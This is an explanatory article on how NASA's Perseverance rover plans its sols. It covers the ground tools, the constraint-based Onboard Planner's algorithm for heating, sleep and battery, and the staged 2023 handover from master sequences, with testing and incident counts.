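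Scientists and engineers across North America and Europe can edit the same COCPIT plan at once. On earlier missions, they had to share screens, ask somebody else to make a change, or merge separate copies. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* that each user's role determines what they can edit. Instrument specialists can change the details of their own observations, while a few "power users" can add activities and change the timing. Users select their own roles, on the honor system. When the team has finished, a power user locks the plan to prevent accidental changes after the final review.

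At first, the team assigned each block of activities an exact time. Copilot added heating and the rover computer's wake-up and shutdown times, and checked that everything fit.

COCPIT has a temporal constraint network, as MAPGEN did, but it only displays warnings when constraints conflict. If someone lengthens a drive so much that the pictures of the new location no longer fit before the radio pass that has to transmit them, COCPIT marks the problem on the timeline. Operators can therefore work on an inconsistent plan, as they could in SPIFe. Copilot is stricter and leaves out any activity that it cannot schedule without breaking a constraint in the model.

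### Entering constraints

The mission adopted constraint-based planning on August 25, 2023, six weeks before the Onboard Planner took over scheduling on the rover. Operators no longer have to choose a start time for each block. They can state the conditions under which it may run:

| Constraint | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | The earliest start and latest end, as a clock time or relative to an event such as sunset | Finish the pictures at least an hour before sunset |
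| Preferred start | A time to aim for within the window, with no guarantee | Start as close as possible to noon |
| Pin | A single permitted start time | Start at 14:00 |
| Dependency | What must happen to another activity first | Photograph the new location only if the drive succeeded |
| Cutoff protection | Time reserved for an important activity, even if an earlier one runs long | Stop the morning's observations in time for the drive |

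MAPGEN treated every time in a window as equally good. The preferred start partly fixes this, but operators still cannot enter how much one group's preference matters compared with another's.

The rover's software can handle more complicated dependencies than COCPIT offers. The ground team left some out deliberately, and *Simple Planner: Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists among its lessons that extra capabilities can make software worse if operators have too much to keep in mind. The activity dictionary supplies heating requirements, the hardware each activity needs, and formulas for its duration, energy use and data volume, so operators don't have to enter these themselves. The tools also automatically add constraints that keep incompatible activities away from radio passes.

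Combining observations into a block caused an unexpected problem. The rover schedules the block as a unit, so the tools have to combine the time windows of everything in it. They originally kept only the period that all the windows shared. If one picture could be taken from 10:00 to 14:00 and another from 13:00 to 16:00, the block would be limited to 13:00 to 14:00.

The designers had chosen this rule so that they would never break a promise to a science team, which might make users lose trust in the software. But Hazelrig and colleagues report that the rule felt "draconian", and that the science teams were willing to accept a looser one that should work 99% of the time. The designers had assumed that scientists would want every limit enforced exactly, but some of the limits were approximate.

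### The file sent to the rover

Copilot converts the finished plan into an Onboard Plan File, which replaces the master sequence that used to start each block at a fixed time. Connell and colleagues compare the two for a sol with three blocks:

| Block | Start time in the master sequence | Instructions in the plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Remote science | 11:54:30 | Run between 11:30 and 13:30; expect 53 minutes; heat the mast and camera |
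| Drive | 13:12:34 | Start after remote science; heat the drive motors; do not overlap a radio pass |
| Pictures after the drive | 15:19:50 | Start after the drive; do not overlap remote science |

The master sequence also set fixed times for waking the computer, shutting it down, and "cleanup" after each block. With a plan file, the rover decides when to wake, heat and sleep, and runs a cleanup only if it has to cut an activity short.

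Each entry also includes a priority, the expected power use and data rate, and the earliest start, latest start and cutoff times. For example, a 40-minute activity that has to end by 15:00 must start by 14:20. Scientists and engineers still write the command sequences inside each block much as before, although they have had to adjust some that relied on exact timing.

### Previewing the rover's schedule

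The schedule the team sees before uplink is a forecast. The rover revises it 16 times a day on average, according to Chien, and people cannot correct a revision before the rover acts on it.

Copilot uses the same core scheduling method as the rover, so its schedule is a first preview of the rover's. A simulator called SSim, built from the rover's flight software, gives a second. Engineers start it from the latest data the rover has sent. SSim checks the plan file, makes a schedule, and then simulates the sol, including the rover's rescheduling. Its main weakness is that it relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge, whereas the rover can measure its own. The actual length of each activity is also unknown in advance, so SSim may reschedule at different moments than the rover does.

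The engineers first intended to simulate a "multiverse" of possible sols and change the plan to prevent bad outcomes, but they settled for simulating the most likely sol and reacting to real problems. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is usually enough because the constraints leave few ways for a sol to unfold. Most cameras work in daylight, for example, and several instruments cannot operate at the same time because they share the arm or the mast. The rover also has its own fault protection. The argument is reasonable for typical sols but weaker for plans in which a small delay could push out an important activity.

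Operators also had to learn how the rover schedules activities. About nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as the constraints allow, even if waiting for a warmer hour would save energy. Experienced operators expected better timing, so the designers taught them to anticipate early starts and added a ground tool that adjusts the constraints to save energy within the operators' time windows.

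Some behavior remained hard to predict. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that their workarounds for heating are invisible to users, so the rover sometimes seems not to "obey the laws of physics". In March 2025 the mission was still using three power models that did not match.

The approved plan is no longer a reliable record of what the rover did, so a program called AutoRML uses the latest downlink to make a copy of the plan with the actual times. The team uses this copy to interpret the data and to start the next simulation.

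### Explaining why an activity was left out

People intend every activity in a plan to happen, so they need to know why when Copilot leaves one out. Copilot schedules activities one at a time, in order of priority, and does not move them once placed. It therefore often leaves out an activity because one it had already placed took the necessary time or energy. A companion program called Crosscheck finds the cause in two stages.

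Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point at which the activity would have failed. Suppose Copilot could not place a picture that was 32nd in order. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with the picture placed after only about half of the activities ahead of it. If the picture fits, the conflict comes later in the order; otherwise, it comes earlier. Each run halves the range, so about five runs are enough. If the picture fits after the first 11 activities but not after the 12th, the 12th is in direct conflict with it, and changing anything that Copilot schedules later will not help.

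Crosscheck then works out which constraints clash at that point. For each kind of constraint on the picture, such as its time window or the hardware it needs, it finds the periods that would satisfy that constraint. It looks first for a constraint with no such period, then for pairs whose periods do not overlap, then for groups of three. There are seven kinds of constraint, and Agrawal and colleagues never found a realistic plan that required a group larger than three. MAPGEN's lists, by contrast, could run to hundreds of constraints.

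*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes an activity that a radio pass ruled out for its entire time window. The science planner could not move the pass, so the practical solution was to change the window. In another case, an activity had to run at the same time as a second one that needed the same hardware, and the planner would probably remove the dependency. The Crosscheck tool identifies such conflicts, but people have to judge which constraint they can change.

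An activity can also fail for lack of energy, and then there may be no single conflicting activity. Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest user first. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, warming the drive motors had used about 232 watt-hours and warming the arm about 162, while everything else on the list came to 36, so dropping a few pictures would have saved very little. But the list also includes energy used before the battery was last full, which cannot have contributed to the shortage.

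Crosscheck gives no written reason when Copilot schedules an activity later than expected. Operators can see the periods that each constraint allowed and work out which constraint ruled out an earlier start. Heating and sleep are considered afterward, so delays they cause are harder to trace.

When a request failed, MAPGEN listed the conflicting constraints, but operators could not use the lists under time pressure. Agrawal and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they contrast it with Crosscheck by saying it did not explicitly indicate why a request failed. The evidence that Crosscheck does better comes from weekly test sessions before the landing. Its developers report that users could in most cases tell what to change from the short notes alone, although newcomers found some terms unfamiliar and needed training. They give no success rates or times and do not compare users with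 and without the tool.

### Valid plans with too little slack

Crosscheck can explain a failure in the ground schedule. Engineers call a plan brittle if it can pass every check on the ground and then lose an activity on Mars because conditions differ slightly from the forecast.

Activities that need heating are especially vulnerable. Suppose the rover must start taking a picture between 11:00 and 11:10, and the camera is expected to take 30 minutes to warm up. The rover starts heating at 10:30, but the morning is colder than predicted and the warm-up takes 45 minutes. The camera isn't ready until 11:15, after the last permitted start time, so the rover drops the picture.

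Operators originally worked around this by hand. This was tedious, and the designers found it very hard to train the whole team to do it consistently, so they automated it. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier and needs the same heat. In the example, the warm-up would begin at 10:10 and finish by 10:55, even on the cold morning. Chien lists three drawbacks: the computer wakes earlier, the heater has to keep the camera warm for another 20 minutes, and the warm-up may use more energy because it happens at a colder time.

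An activity that runs long can also delay a later one past its latest allowed start time. If a drive must begin by 13:00 and the observations before it need ten minutes of cleanup, stopping the observations at 12:50 lets the drive start on time. The rover loses the end of the observations only if they run long. In a master sequence, the team would have had to reserve the extra time in advance.

The 15-minute threshold is crude because it ignores how uncertain each activity is. Fifteen minutes may be plenty when temperatures are steady but too little when they are not. *Temporal Brittleness Analysis of Task Networks for Planetary Rovers*, by Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, proposes a more precise measure based on how far an activity's duration can depart from the forecast before the plan is no longer dynamically controllable, meaning that the executive can no longer be sure of meeting every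 constraint by reacting to events. But this gives only the size of the safety margin, and five minutes might be ample for a picture but nearly useless for a drive.

Chien notes that a useful warning would also need a model of how likely each activity is to overrun by a given amount. The rover's history could help build this model, since it had carried out 11,864 activities under the Onboard Planner by September 25, 2025. With such estimates, software could simulate a sol many times and count how often each activity failed. Before the rover landed, JPL researchers had built a tool that did this with the ground scheduler. Operators could use the failure counts to decide whether to widen a window, spend energy on earlier heating, or accept the risk.

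## How Perseverance's Onboard Planner schedules a sol

For more than two years after Perseverance landed in February 2021, the ground team scheduled everything the rover did (Chien, Francis and Gaines 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The Onboard Planner now does most of that scheduling. It takes a list of activities from Earth, works out when each can run, and adds the heating, wake-ups and shutdowns they need, but it does not choose new targets or observations.

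### The master sequence

The master sequence, which every earlier Mars rover also used, could cover one or more sols. It started a series of smaller sequences, called submasters, each of which ran one block of work, such as a drive. Parjan and Gaines point out that operators could not make one block wait for the result of another with this arrangement. Operators padded each block with extra time instead, and on Curiosity activities took on average 28% less time than planned.

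Teams padded the blocks because one that overran could cancel the next and everything that depended on it, and people on Earth then had to work out where the plan had broken off. According to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022), teams chose durations long enough to keep such cancellations below one plan in 100. They accepted losing a little time on nearly every sol to avoid occasional large losses.

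The margin for heating also wasted energy, because a part that warmed up early had to stay warm until its activity was scheduled to start. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, has an ideal temperature as well as a minimum one. Chien reports that the old method often left it above its ideal temperature when it took measurements.

### What the planner receives

The plan file holds up to 100 activities. It gives the details of each one and sets limits for the whole plan: the lowest charge the battery may reach, the charge that must remain at handover (when the next plan takes over), and the amount of new data the rover may collect.

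Some activities must never overlap, and the ground tools mark these with a shared label. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017) explain in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* that people on the ground decide what each label means. A label can keep the arm and the wheels from moving at the same time, for example, or separate two activities that both need a lot of computing. The onboard software enforces every label in the same way.

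Operators can also make an activity depend on the outcome of an earlier one. Suppose the rover should drive, photograph its new location, and then observe the sky. The photographs require a successful drive. The sky observation only has to avoid interfering with the photographs, so its condition is that they have finished or that the planner has not scheduled them. If the condition were only that they have finished, a failed drive would prevent both observations.

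### One activity at a time

Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, lays out the algorithm, which runs from the top each time the rover needs a new schedule:

1. Read the rover's current state, including its battery charge and which activities have finished.
2. Place the radio passes, whose times are fixed, and any activities that are about to start.
3. Take the remaining activity with the highest priority.
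4. Find every start time that satisfies its time window, its dependencies, and the limits on hardware, power and data.
5. Add any heating it needs.
6. Add any time the rover must be awake for it, and check the battery.
7. Place the activity, or leave it out if no start time works.
8. Go back to step 3 until no activities remain.

In step 4, the planner uses timelines, which are forecasts of how each resource will change over the sol. Each timeline can rule out some of the start times that the others allow. Take a 30-minute picture that must run between 10:00 and 15:00:

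| Limit | Start times still possible |
|---|---|
| The picture's own window | 10:00–14:30 |
| Another instrument is using the mast until 11:00 | 11:00–14:30 |
| A radio pass runs from 12:00 to 12:30 | 11:00–11:30 and 12:30–14:30 |
| Other work leaves too little power from 12:45 to 14:00 | 11:00–11:30 and 14:00–14:30 |

If the operators asked for a picture near noon, the planner tries 11:30 first. After placing it, the planner adds the picture's use of power, data and hardware to the timelines, and every activity it schedules afterwards has to fit around that use.

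Within a run, the Onboard Planner never backtracks to move or remove an activity it has placed. Copilot, on the ground, does not either, but Remote Agent's planner did. The next run reschedules from scratch every activity that has not yet begun, so an activity left out of the 10:00 plan may be included in the 11:00 plan.

After the last activity, the planner checks whether the battery would charge past its upper limit. If so, it keeps the rover awake longer to use up energy.

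### Heating

In his later talk, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (2025), Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the planner. A rover part needs one period of heating to warm up and another to stay warm while in use. If two activities use the same part close together, the planner can keep it warm between them or let it cool and heat it again. Some heating can run while the rover sleeps. At some hours, the air is too cold for the heater to work.

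The length of the warm-up depends on when it begins, because the air warms and cools during the sol. But the planner starts from the time the part must be ready, so it has to work backward. Suppose the tables from Earth give these figures for a camera:

| Heating starts | Time needed | Camera ready |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 60 min | 10:00 |
| 9:10 | 55 min | 10:05 |
| 9:20 | 50 min | 10:10 |

For the rover to take a picture at 10:10, heating has to start at 9:20. An early version of the software calculated this start time by root finding, which repeats a calculation until it closes in on a solution. The developers replaced it with a table arranged by the time the part must be ready, so the planner only has to look up the start time for 10:10. They also divided the sol into ten-minute intervals and treated the temperature as constant within each.

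The schedule contains only a forecast of the heating. During the sol, a separate program monitors the actual temperatures, starts the heater later on a warm morning and runs it longer on a cold one. Operators can therefore use temperature forecasts that are closer to what they expect.

### Sleep and the battery

Perseverance's generator produces electricity steadily from the heat of radioactive decay. The rover's computer alone, when awake, uses more power than the generator supplies, so the battery can recharge only while the rover sleeps. The planner therefore assumes that the rover is asleep unless an activity needs it awake.

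*Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and Agrawal, 2020) gives 10 minutes for the rover to shut down, a minimum of 20 minutes for sleep, and 5 minutes to wake. If two activities are less than 35 minutes apart, the rover has no time to sleep between them, so the planner keeps it awake.

The energy an activity requires therefore depends on when the planner schedules it. In a hypothetical case, the battery must never fall below 500 watt-hours, and its lowest point in the schedule so far is 560. A half-hour observation uses 20 watt-hours, and keeping the rover awake for that half hour uses another 75. If the rover will be awake anyway, adding the observation lowers the minimum to 540, which is acceptable. If the rover has to stay awake for it, the minimum drops to 465, and the planner rejects that start time.

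Chi, Chien and Agrawal compared three ways to run this check:

- **Maximum duration:** Assume the longest period awake that any start time in the interval could require.
- **Linear:** Calculate exactly which start times the battery allows.
- **Probe:** Pick the start time closest to the preferred one, calculate its exact cost, and accept or reject only that time.

All three methods respect the battery limit if the forecast is right, but only the linear method finds every workable start time. The researchers tested them on a workstation, using simulated sols with 20 to 40 activities and different starting levels of charge. The maximum-duration method scheduled the fewest activities. Over a whole sol, the probe method did about as well as the linear method. Because the scheduler doesn't look ahead, the linear method could fit in one long activity that then left no room for several short ones.

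The methods also differ only near the edges of sleep periods, and Perseverance wakes up and shuts down quickly. When the researchers lengthened the wake-up to 30 minutes and the shutdown to 60, the exact method did better. But it roughly doubled the scheduler's total running time, so the team flew the probe method. A rover that took an hour to shut down might need the exact one.

### Between schedules

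Onboard scheduling needs two programs. The planner makes the schedule, and the plan controller carries it out, checking about once a second whether anything should start or stop. Five kinds of event trigger a new schedule:

- A new plan file starts.
- The rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or the software stops it or gives up on starting it.
- An activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled.
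- A timer runs out, about once an hour while the rover is awake.

The number of new schedules per sol has ranged from 5 to 55.

The controller handles smaller deviations with what the team calls flexible execution. If the rover is idle and the next activity's conditions already hold, the controller starts it early. If an activity cannot start on time because the previous one is still running or the camera is still cold, the controller delays it. If the delay grows too long, the controller vetoes the activity, and the planner tries to reschedule it.

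An activity due to start in the next few seconds could miss its start time while the planner is making a new schedule. The planner therefore leaves a commit window, a short period at the start of each new schedule in which it adds no new activities. Activities already due in that window pass to the controller, which makes the final check before starting them. If the planner finishes sooner than expected, the controller can move the next activity into the unused part of the window.

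The planner starts sequences that people wrote rather than commanding the wheels or cameras directly, and it cannot change the radio passes. Its requests to sleep or wake go through the same program, with the same checks, as a shutdown command from Earth. Fault protection still monitors power, battery charge and temperature. These safeguards limit the damage a bad schedule can cause, but they do little to catch a safe schedule that leaves out something important, as happened on Earth Observing One.

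### A slow computer

The planner shares a 133 MHz processor with about 90 other tasks. According to Gaines, it has 45,000 lines of code, about 5% of the rover's flight software, and uses 4 megabytes of memory. Processor time was much scarcer. If the planner had low priority, other tasks would keep interrupting it, and the idle time it was meant to recover would be gone by the time it finished. If it had high priority, it could delay the program that steers the rover around obstacles.

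The team put the planner just above the steering program and limited how often it runs. Flexible execution handles small deviations without a new schedule, and a throttle keeps runs from happening too close together. The planner also considers only a limited number of activities at once. The rest wait in a "hopper" and move up as others finish. The developers had postponed this feature to a later release, but brought it forward when tests showed that multi-sol plans needed more activities than expected.

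JPL researchers had studied the running time since 2017, years before landing. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give the resulting formula for the number of steps in a scheduling run. For long lists of activities, the largest term simplifies to

(8 + 128(1 + p)³) × n³

where n is the number of activities and p stands for the number of preheats. Doubling the number of activities makes this term eight times as large. Going from no preheats to one raises the number in front of n³ from 136 to 1,032, so heating is expensive in computing time as well as in energy. The analysis also singled out the battery forecast as the slowest kind of timeline to check, because a change at 10:00 alters the predicted charge for the rest of the sol.

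The same work led to the proof that the scheduler always terminates. The planner does not backtrack, so it goes through its finite list of activities only once. For each activity, it checks a finite number of timelines and heating intervals, and each placement adds a limited number of new entries to them. The root-finding step was not guaranteed to end, because it repeated until it found an answer, and the lookup table removed that problem.

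The proof guarantees that the planner's search will end, but the result can still be late because more urgent tasks can interrupt the planner. It covers only the algorithm, not the messages the planner exchanges with other programs, so a similar proof would not have caught Remote Agent's deadlock.

The team relied on estimates and measurements to assess the planner's speed. It designed the planner to finish each run in less than 30 seconds, with an upper limit of 60. In the first year or so of use, more than 6,500 runs averaged 6 seconds each. At about 16 runs per sol, scheduling took roughly a minute and a half each sol.

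The researchers later built a model that predicted how long each run would take, so that the planner could shorten the commit window for runs likely to finish quickly. They left it out of the flight software because the gain did not justify the extra code and testing. Flexible execution already recovered some of the same time.

### A drive that ends 30 minutes early

In a hypothetical sol, the rover starts driving at 11:00 and the team expects it to arrive at 13:00. It then has to take pictures for 40 minutes and sleep until 15:25, when it wakes for a radio pass. During the drive it navigates with the cameras on its mast, so the mast is already warm when the rover arrives.

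In the master sequence, the team has to set times in advance, so it allows 30 minutes after the expected arrival for margin and cleanup, schedules the pictures for 13:30, and allows another 20 minutes after them. In the plan file, the team writes only that the pictures need a successful drive and must start by 14:30.

On Mars the ground is firmer than expected, and the drive ends at 12:30.

| Time | Master sequence | Onboard Planner |
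|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | The rover waits, awake | The planner makes a new schedule |
| 12:31 | Waiting | The pictures start |
| 13:11 | Waiting | The pictures end and the rover starts to shut down |
| 13:21 | Waiting | The rover is asleep |
| 13:30 | The pictures start | Asleep |
| 14:10 | The pictures end and the rover waits | Asleep |
| 14:30 | The rover starts to shut down | Asleep |
| 14:40 | The rover is asleep | Asleep |
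| 15:25 | The rover wakes | The rover wakes |

The rover sleeps for 124 minutes under the Onboard Planner, compared with 45 under the master sequence. Of the 79 extra minutes, 30 come from the early arrival and nearly all the rest from margin that the plan file did not have to reserve, so the planner would have saved time even if the drive had ended exactly when expected. The mast heater also runs for an hour less, because it does not have to keep the cameras warm until 13:30.

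If the drive instead runs 30 minutes late, the master sequence would have to cut it off before 13:30 to leave time for cleanup. The controller can let the drive finish, delay the pictures until 13:30, and still have the rover asleep by 14:20.

### Optional activities

In the planner's first release, activities kept their order, and the rover mostly used the time saved to sleep. The extra energy helps on later sols only if the battery has room for it. Parjan and Gaines report that in the first months about 20% of the savings went to waste because the battery was already at its limit.

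The second release lets the rover use the savings on the same sol. Operators can mark an activity as optional, to be run only if there is enough time and energy. Optional activities rank below all mandatory ones, so the planner cannot give them resources that a mandatory activity needs. In the 2017 design, optional activities also had to stay within the limits on battery charge and data at handover. Mandatory activities could exceed those limits because the ground team was responsible for checking that they fit.

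Suppose the scientists in the example had added an optional half-hour sky observation. At first the planner leaves it out because the battery would end the sol too low. After the rover arrives early, the battery forecast improves, and the planner schedules the observation from 13:11 to 13:41. The rover still sleeps for 94 minutes, 49 more than under the master sequence.

Ground planners do not count optional activities against their energy forecast, which is still pessimistic. Hazelrig and colleagues classify this practice as "Lie". In Chien's informal count of more than 300 sols, 96% of optional activities ran. Labeling an activity optional has therefore become partly a way to plan work that the forecast would wrongly have excluded. People still choose every optional activity, and the onboard planner determines only whether it fits.

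### Predictable rules and missed chances

Rabideau and Benowitz chose the simple algorithm mainly because the computer was slow. The choice was easier because the mission did not require the best possible schedule, the largest number of activities, or even that every mandatory activity be scheduled. Rabideau and Benowitz also wanted operators to find the software relatively predictable. Only activities the planner placed earlier can keep an activity out of the schedule, and the ground team sets that order, so an operator can protect an observation by raising its priority. A planner that backtracks is less predictable because a small change to a low-priority request can rearrange everything else.

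As a result, the planner misses some schedules that a person would find at once. Rabideau and Benowitz give a case with two activities that cannot overlap. The first has the higher priority and can run at any time. The second can start only at the beginning of the plan. The planner puts the first activity at the beginning, because that is the earliest time available, and then has no place for the second, although both would fit in the opposite order.

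The operators could avoid this by giving the second activity the higher priority or by setting a later preferred time for the first. Either way, they do part of the search on the ground, before anyone knows how the sol will go. They must also place an activity that depends on another after it in the priority order, even if it matters more to the scientists, because otherwise the planner would consider it too early and reject it. The team debated whether the rover should sort out these dependencies itself, but left the job to the operators because a rover that reordered the list could override their intentions.

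A sol is hard to predict even though the planner's rules are simple. Reich and Chien note that the schedule is sensitive to durations, temperatures, available energy and whether each activity succeeds, and each new schedule adds another point where the sol can take a different course. Operators can often guess what the rover will do and can usually explain afterward why it did it, but they cannot list everything it might do.

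## How scheduling was handed over on Perseverance

In 2016, JPL engineers began developing Simple Planner, which consists of the Onboard Planner and its ground tools and procedures. They hoped to have it in use within 90 days of Perseverance's landing, but the Onboard Planner didn't take over scheduling until October 5, 2023, 959 days after the landing. Until then the mission relied on master sequences, although JPL (2024) says in an overview of the project that Perseverance had to get more done per sol than Curiosity.

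### Testing with real plans

The delay helped the testers. They did most of the testing for the first release in spring 2022, when Perseverance had already carried out more than a year of plans. They converted some of these into plan files and ran them again with the planner in control. Reich and Chien say that the team dropped a formal campaign of randomized tests because it had real data on durations, temperatures and battery charge. They add that randomized tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

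The team mainly tested one capability at a time, such as heating, dependencies between activities, waking and sleeping, the change from one plan to the next, and interaction with fault protection. Such tests can miss failures that occur only when several conditions combine, as Remote Agent's testers had discovered. The converted plans supplemented these tests and covered some combinations, because they included drives, drilling and imaging under real conditions. The Onboard Planner also never backtracks, so it cannot get stuck in a long search as Remote Agent's planner did.

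The team ran 182 test cases, mostly in a software simulator that ran several times faster than real time, and filed 59 problem reports. Parjan and Gaines write that when developers fixed a bug, the testers repeated a large share of the earlier tests on the new release. Remote Agent's team had refused many fixes because it had no time to retest. By February 2025, Perseverance's planner had made nearly 7,000 schedules on Mars, and operations there had produced six more incident reports about it.

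### Three trials on Mars

The mission tried the planner on board the rover between May and July 2023. Waldram, who leads the Simple Planner work at JPL, describes three "first-time activities" in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (2025).

| Trial | What the planner controlled | Activities in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rover for about 30 minutes, including early and late starts and stopping an activity that ran too long | Dummies that moved no hardware |
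| 2 | Radio contacts, shutdown, wake-up, and heating while the rover was awake or asleep | Dummies |
| 3 | The rover for a whole sol | Real engineering and science work |

In the first trial, the team also practiced deactivating the planner's plan, so it had tested a way to take back control before giving the planner any real work.

All three trials succeeded, showing that the software worked on the real rover. But engineers had written the plans well in advance and fitted them into the usual process, so the trials did not show that a shift of operators could write a sound plan in a few hours.

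### Preparing the operators

The team tested the handover to the Onboard Planner on Earth, using a nearly identical copy of the rover. In July 2022 a small group planned a sol of remote observations and ran it on the copy. In November it tried a fuller cycle, including the first drive under the planner's control and a second planning session that used the results. Seven tabletop exercises followed between April and September 2023. In one, staff practiced switching from the Onboard Planner to master sequences and back.

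In July 2023 the team taught a course called Flight School, with seven live sessions and more than ten hours of material. More than 150 people from the mission took part. They learned how to write constraints, check a plan before uplink, interpret the data afterward, and respond when something went wrong.

The main rehearsal ran from August 2 to 14. Teams planned a sol using the normal facilities, procedures and deadlines, ran the plan on the copy of the rover, and used the resulting data to plan the next sol. Perseverance was still working on Mars, so people had to rehearse on their days off. Waldram says JPL had rarely, if ever, attempted such a rehearsal while a rover was operating.

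The team judged that it had fully met 18 of its 19 objectives. The exception was heating that had to continue from one plan into the next, which worked only partly. Some objectives, such as understanding how the new method differed from the old, are hard to measure, so the score depends partly on the team's opinion.

After the rehearsal, operators spent six weeks planning real sols with constraints before the rover started to schedule from them.

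When the planner took over scheduling, the mission added an expert called the OBP (Onboard Planner) Chair to the planning shifts. The Chair helped others predict and interpret the planner's behavior, checked the new files, and prepared the record of what the rover had done. The designers meant the job to be temporary, and after about six months other engineers had taken over its duties. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), an interview study with staff from two earlier Mars surface missions, found that some coordinating roles on those missions had appeared only months after operations began.

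### What scientists kept

The instrument teams met weekly with the Simple Planner team from February to May 2023 to work out how their observations would fit the new method. The scientists heard four main assurances:

- The rover may change the time of an activity, but scientists still decide when it is allowed to happen.
- Scientists still decide what the activity contains.
- The new system will not make the science worse, and may allow more of it.
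- The change is worth the effort, because the rover's generator weakens with age and saving power will matter more.

After the handover, scientists usually knew only a range of possible start times for an observation before uplink, where previously they had known the exact time. They could still fix an observation to one time, but doing so gave up the flexibility that saves energy.

The third was a prediction, and the two JPL accounts suggest different outcomes for SHERLOC, the spectrometer on the arm. Chien uses it as an example of better science, because the rover can start heating it later on a warm day. Waldram lists it among the hardware that fits the new system badly, because its safe temperature range is narrow and it tolerates flexible heating poorly. Both can be true, since starting the heating later can correct one problem while changing its timing causes another. Neither account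 gives figures for measurement quality.

### Stage one: shifting times

The mission began with a restricted version of the system, which Waldram compares to an accordion. Activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but their order stayed the same. Operators could therefore still read a sol's plan as a fixed list, and unexpected events could change only the times on it.

Waldram writes that operators came to trust the planner as they got used to constraints, as developers confirmed that the ground tools encoded those constraints correctly, and as the planner began to save time and energy. He gives no survey or interview evidence for this. After that, apart from urgent fixes, the team's main priority was to lift the restrictions it had imposed for stage one, because those restrictions left much of the planner's flexibility unused. Parjan and Gaines, writing during stage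 one, expected stage two in spring 2024.

### Stage two: changing the order

In stage two, the planner may reorder activities wherever the operators' constraints allow. Suppose the plan lists an arm measurement and then a movie of the sky, and the arm takes 40 minutes longer than expected to warm up. In stage one the movie has to wait for the measurement, but in stage two the planner can run it while the arm is still warming.

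Drives can also last longer. The rover may start driving as soon as its motors are warm and the earlier work is done, and continue until a fixed cutoff time if the battery allows. Operators must not plan to let the battery fall below 40% of full charge, but their forecasts are pessimistic, so the battery often has enough charge for a drive that looked too long when it was planned on Earth. If the charge does fall too low, commands that people have written into the drive's own sequence stop the drive, so the planner only has to schedule its start.

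The third addition was optional activities. Atmospheric observations suit this well because they are short and the team wants them at about the same time each day. Waldram quotes a scientist who wrote that "'optional' is our friend with OBP" after a dust-devil movie ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for catching dust devils. The planner has no information about dust devils and usually starts activities as early as it can, so the better timing was luck. On another sol, the same rule could move a movie away from the best hour unless scientists set a narrower window.

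### Features the mission left off

The rover carries code for several abilities that the mission has not switched on and does not intend to:

| Feature | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Expanding activities | Lengthen an activity to use spare time or energy |
| Switch groups | Choose between versions of one activity, such as a long and a short panorama |
| Preferred time | Aim for a particular moment within the allowed window |
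| Complex dependencies | Combine several conditions with "and" and "or" |
| Pause for UHF | Interrupt an activity for a radio pass |
| Data volume optimization | Fit the schedule more closely to limits on new data |

Waldram says that the reasons varied, but that in each case the benefit to operators did not justify the work of testing the feature, writing procedures for it and rehearsing them across teams. Parjan and Gaines had expected stage two to include expanding activities. Longer drives bring some of the same benefit with less new behavior to test.

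Operators can enter a preferred time for an activity in COCPIT, the ground planning tool, but by Waldram's account the rover does not use it. This helps explain the early starts that puzzled experienced operators. Scientists who want a particular time have to narrow the activity's time window, as MAPGEN's users did.

The team was less willing to leave whole kinds of work out of the new system. Before the handover, a working group listed everything operators could do with master sequences and looked for a way to do each task with the new system. If even one kind of sol had needed the old method, the mission would have had to maintain both sets of tools and train people in both, which would have created more chances for a wrong command. The group accepted inelegant solutions as long as they worked and did not burden operators unreasonably.

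Some solutions were awkward. In the arm that handles rock samples, the switch that turns a heater on and off puts extra mechanical load on the arm, which can distort its force readings, trigger fault protection or damage hardware. The planner normally lets the rover sleep whenever possible, but operators have to force it to stay awake through several activities in a row when this arm handles samples.

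### Incidents

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission filed 159 reports of incidents and surprises of every kind. Waldram links 25 of them, about 16%, to Simple Planner, a count that includes anything that was new in operations. The team caught far more of these problems on the ground, for instance in the simulation before uplink, than on the rover.

Six of the 25 concerned activities that failed:

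- **Heating information (three and a half).** New scripts prepare the heating data that the rover needs, but people still have to review the results by hand and sometimes make mistakes. The ground tools also needed an automatic safeguard for plans with too little slack.
- **The planner's own software (one and a half).** In one case, an activity did not get a place in the schedule, and the software was only part of the cause. In the other, an unusual way of activating a plan through an orbiter's radio link exposed a flaw, and the rover rejected the plan file.
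- **A ground process (one).** The error came from the way people used a ground tool.

Other reports involved power models that disagreed and a ground model that was wrong about which activities could run at the same time. Most of these failures therefore began with information from Earth. A planner can follow its rules correctly and still fail if the heating table is wrong, and people produce many more of these tables and limits for a planner than they did for a master sequence.

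Engineers can usually reconstruct what happened. The rover sends back a snapshot of each schedule with the conditions at its start and end, and a program on Earth reruns the planner's code from the same conditions and records every step.

Waldram calls the 25 reports a small fraction of the total, which is fair for a system that had changed nearly every part of the planning shift. But he gives no count for a comparable period before the handover, so the share does not show whether operations became more or less prone to error. The severity of the incidents is more informative. None forced the mission to return to master sequences, which it did only for a flight software update and for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact.

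### Two years of use

The planner's workload grew steadily:

| By | Plans | Sols | Activities run | Distance driven | Rock cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km | 4 |
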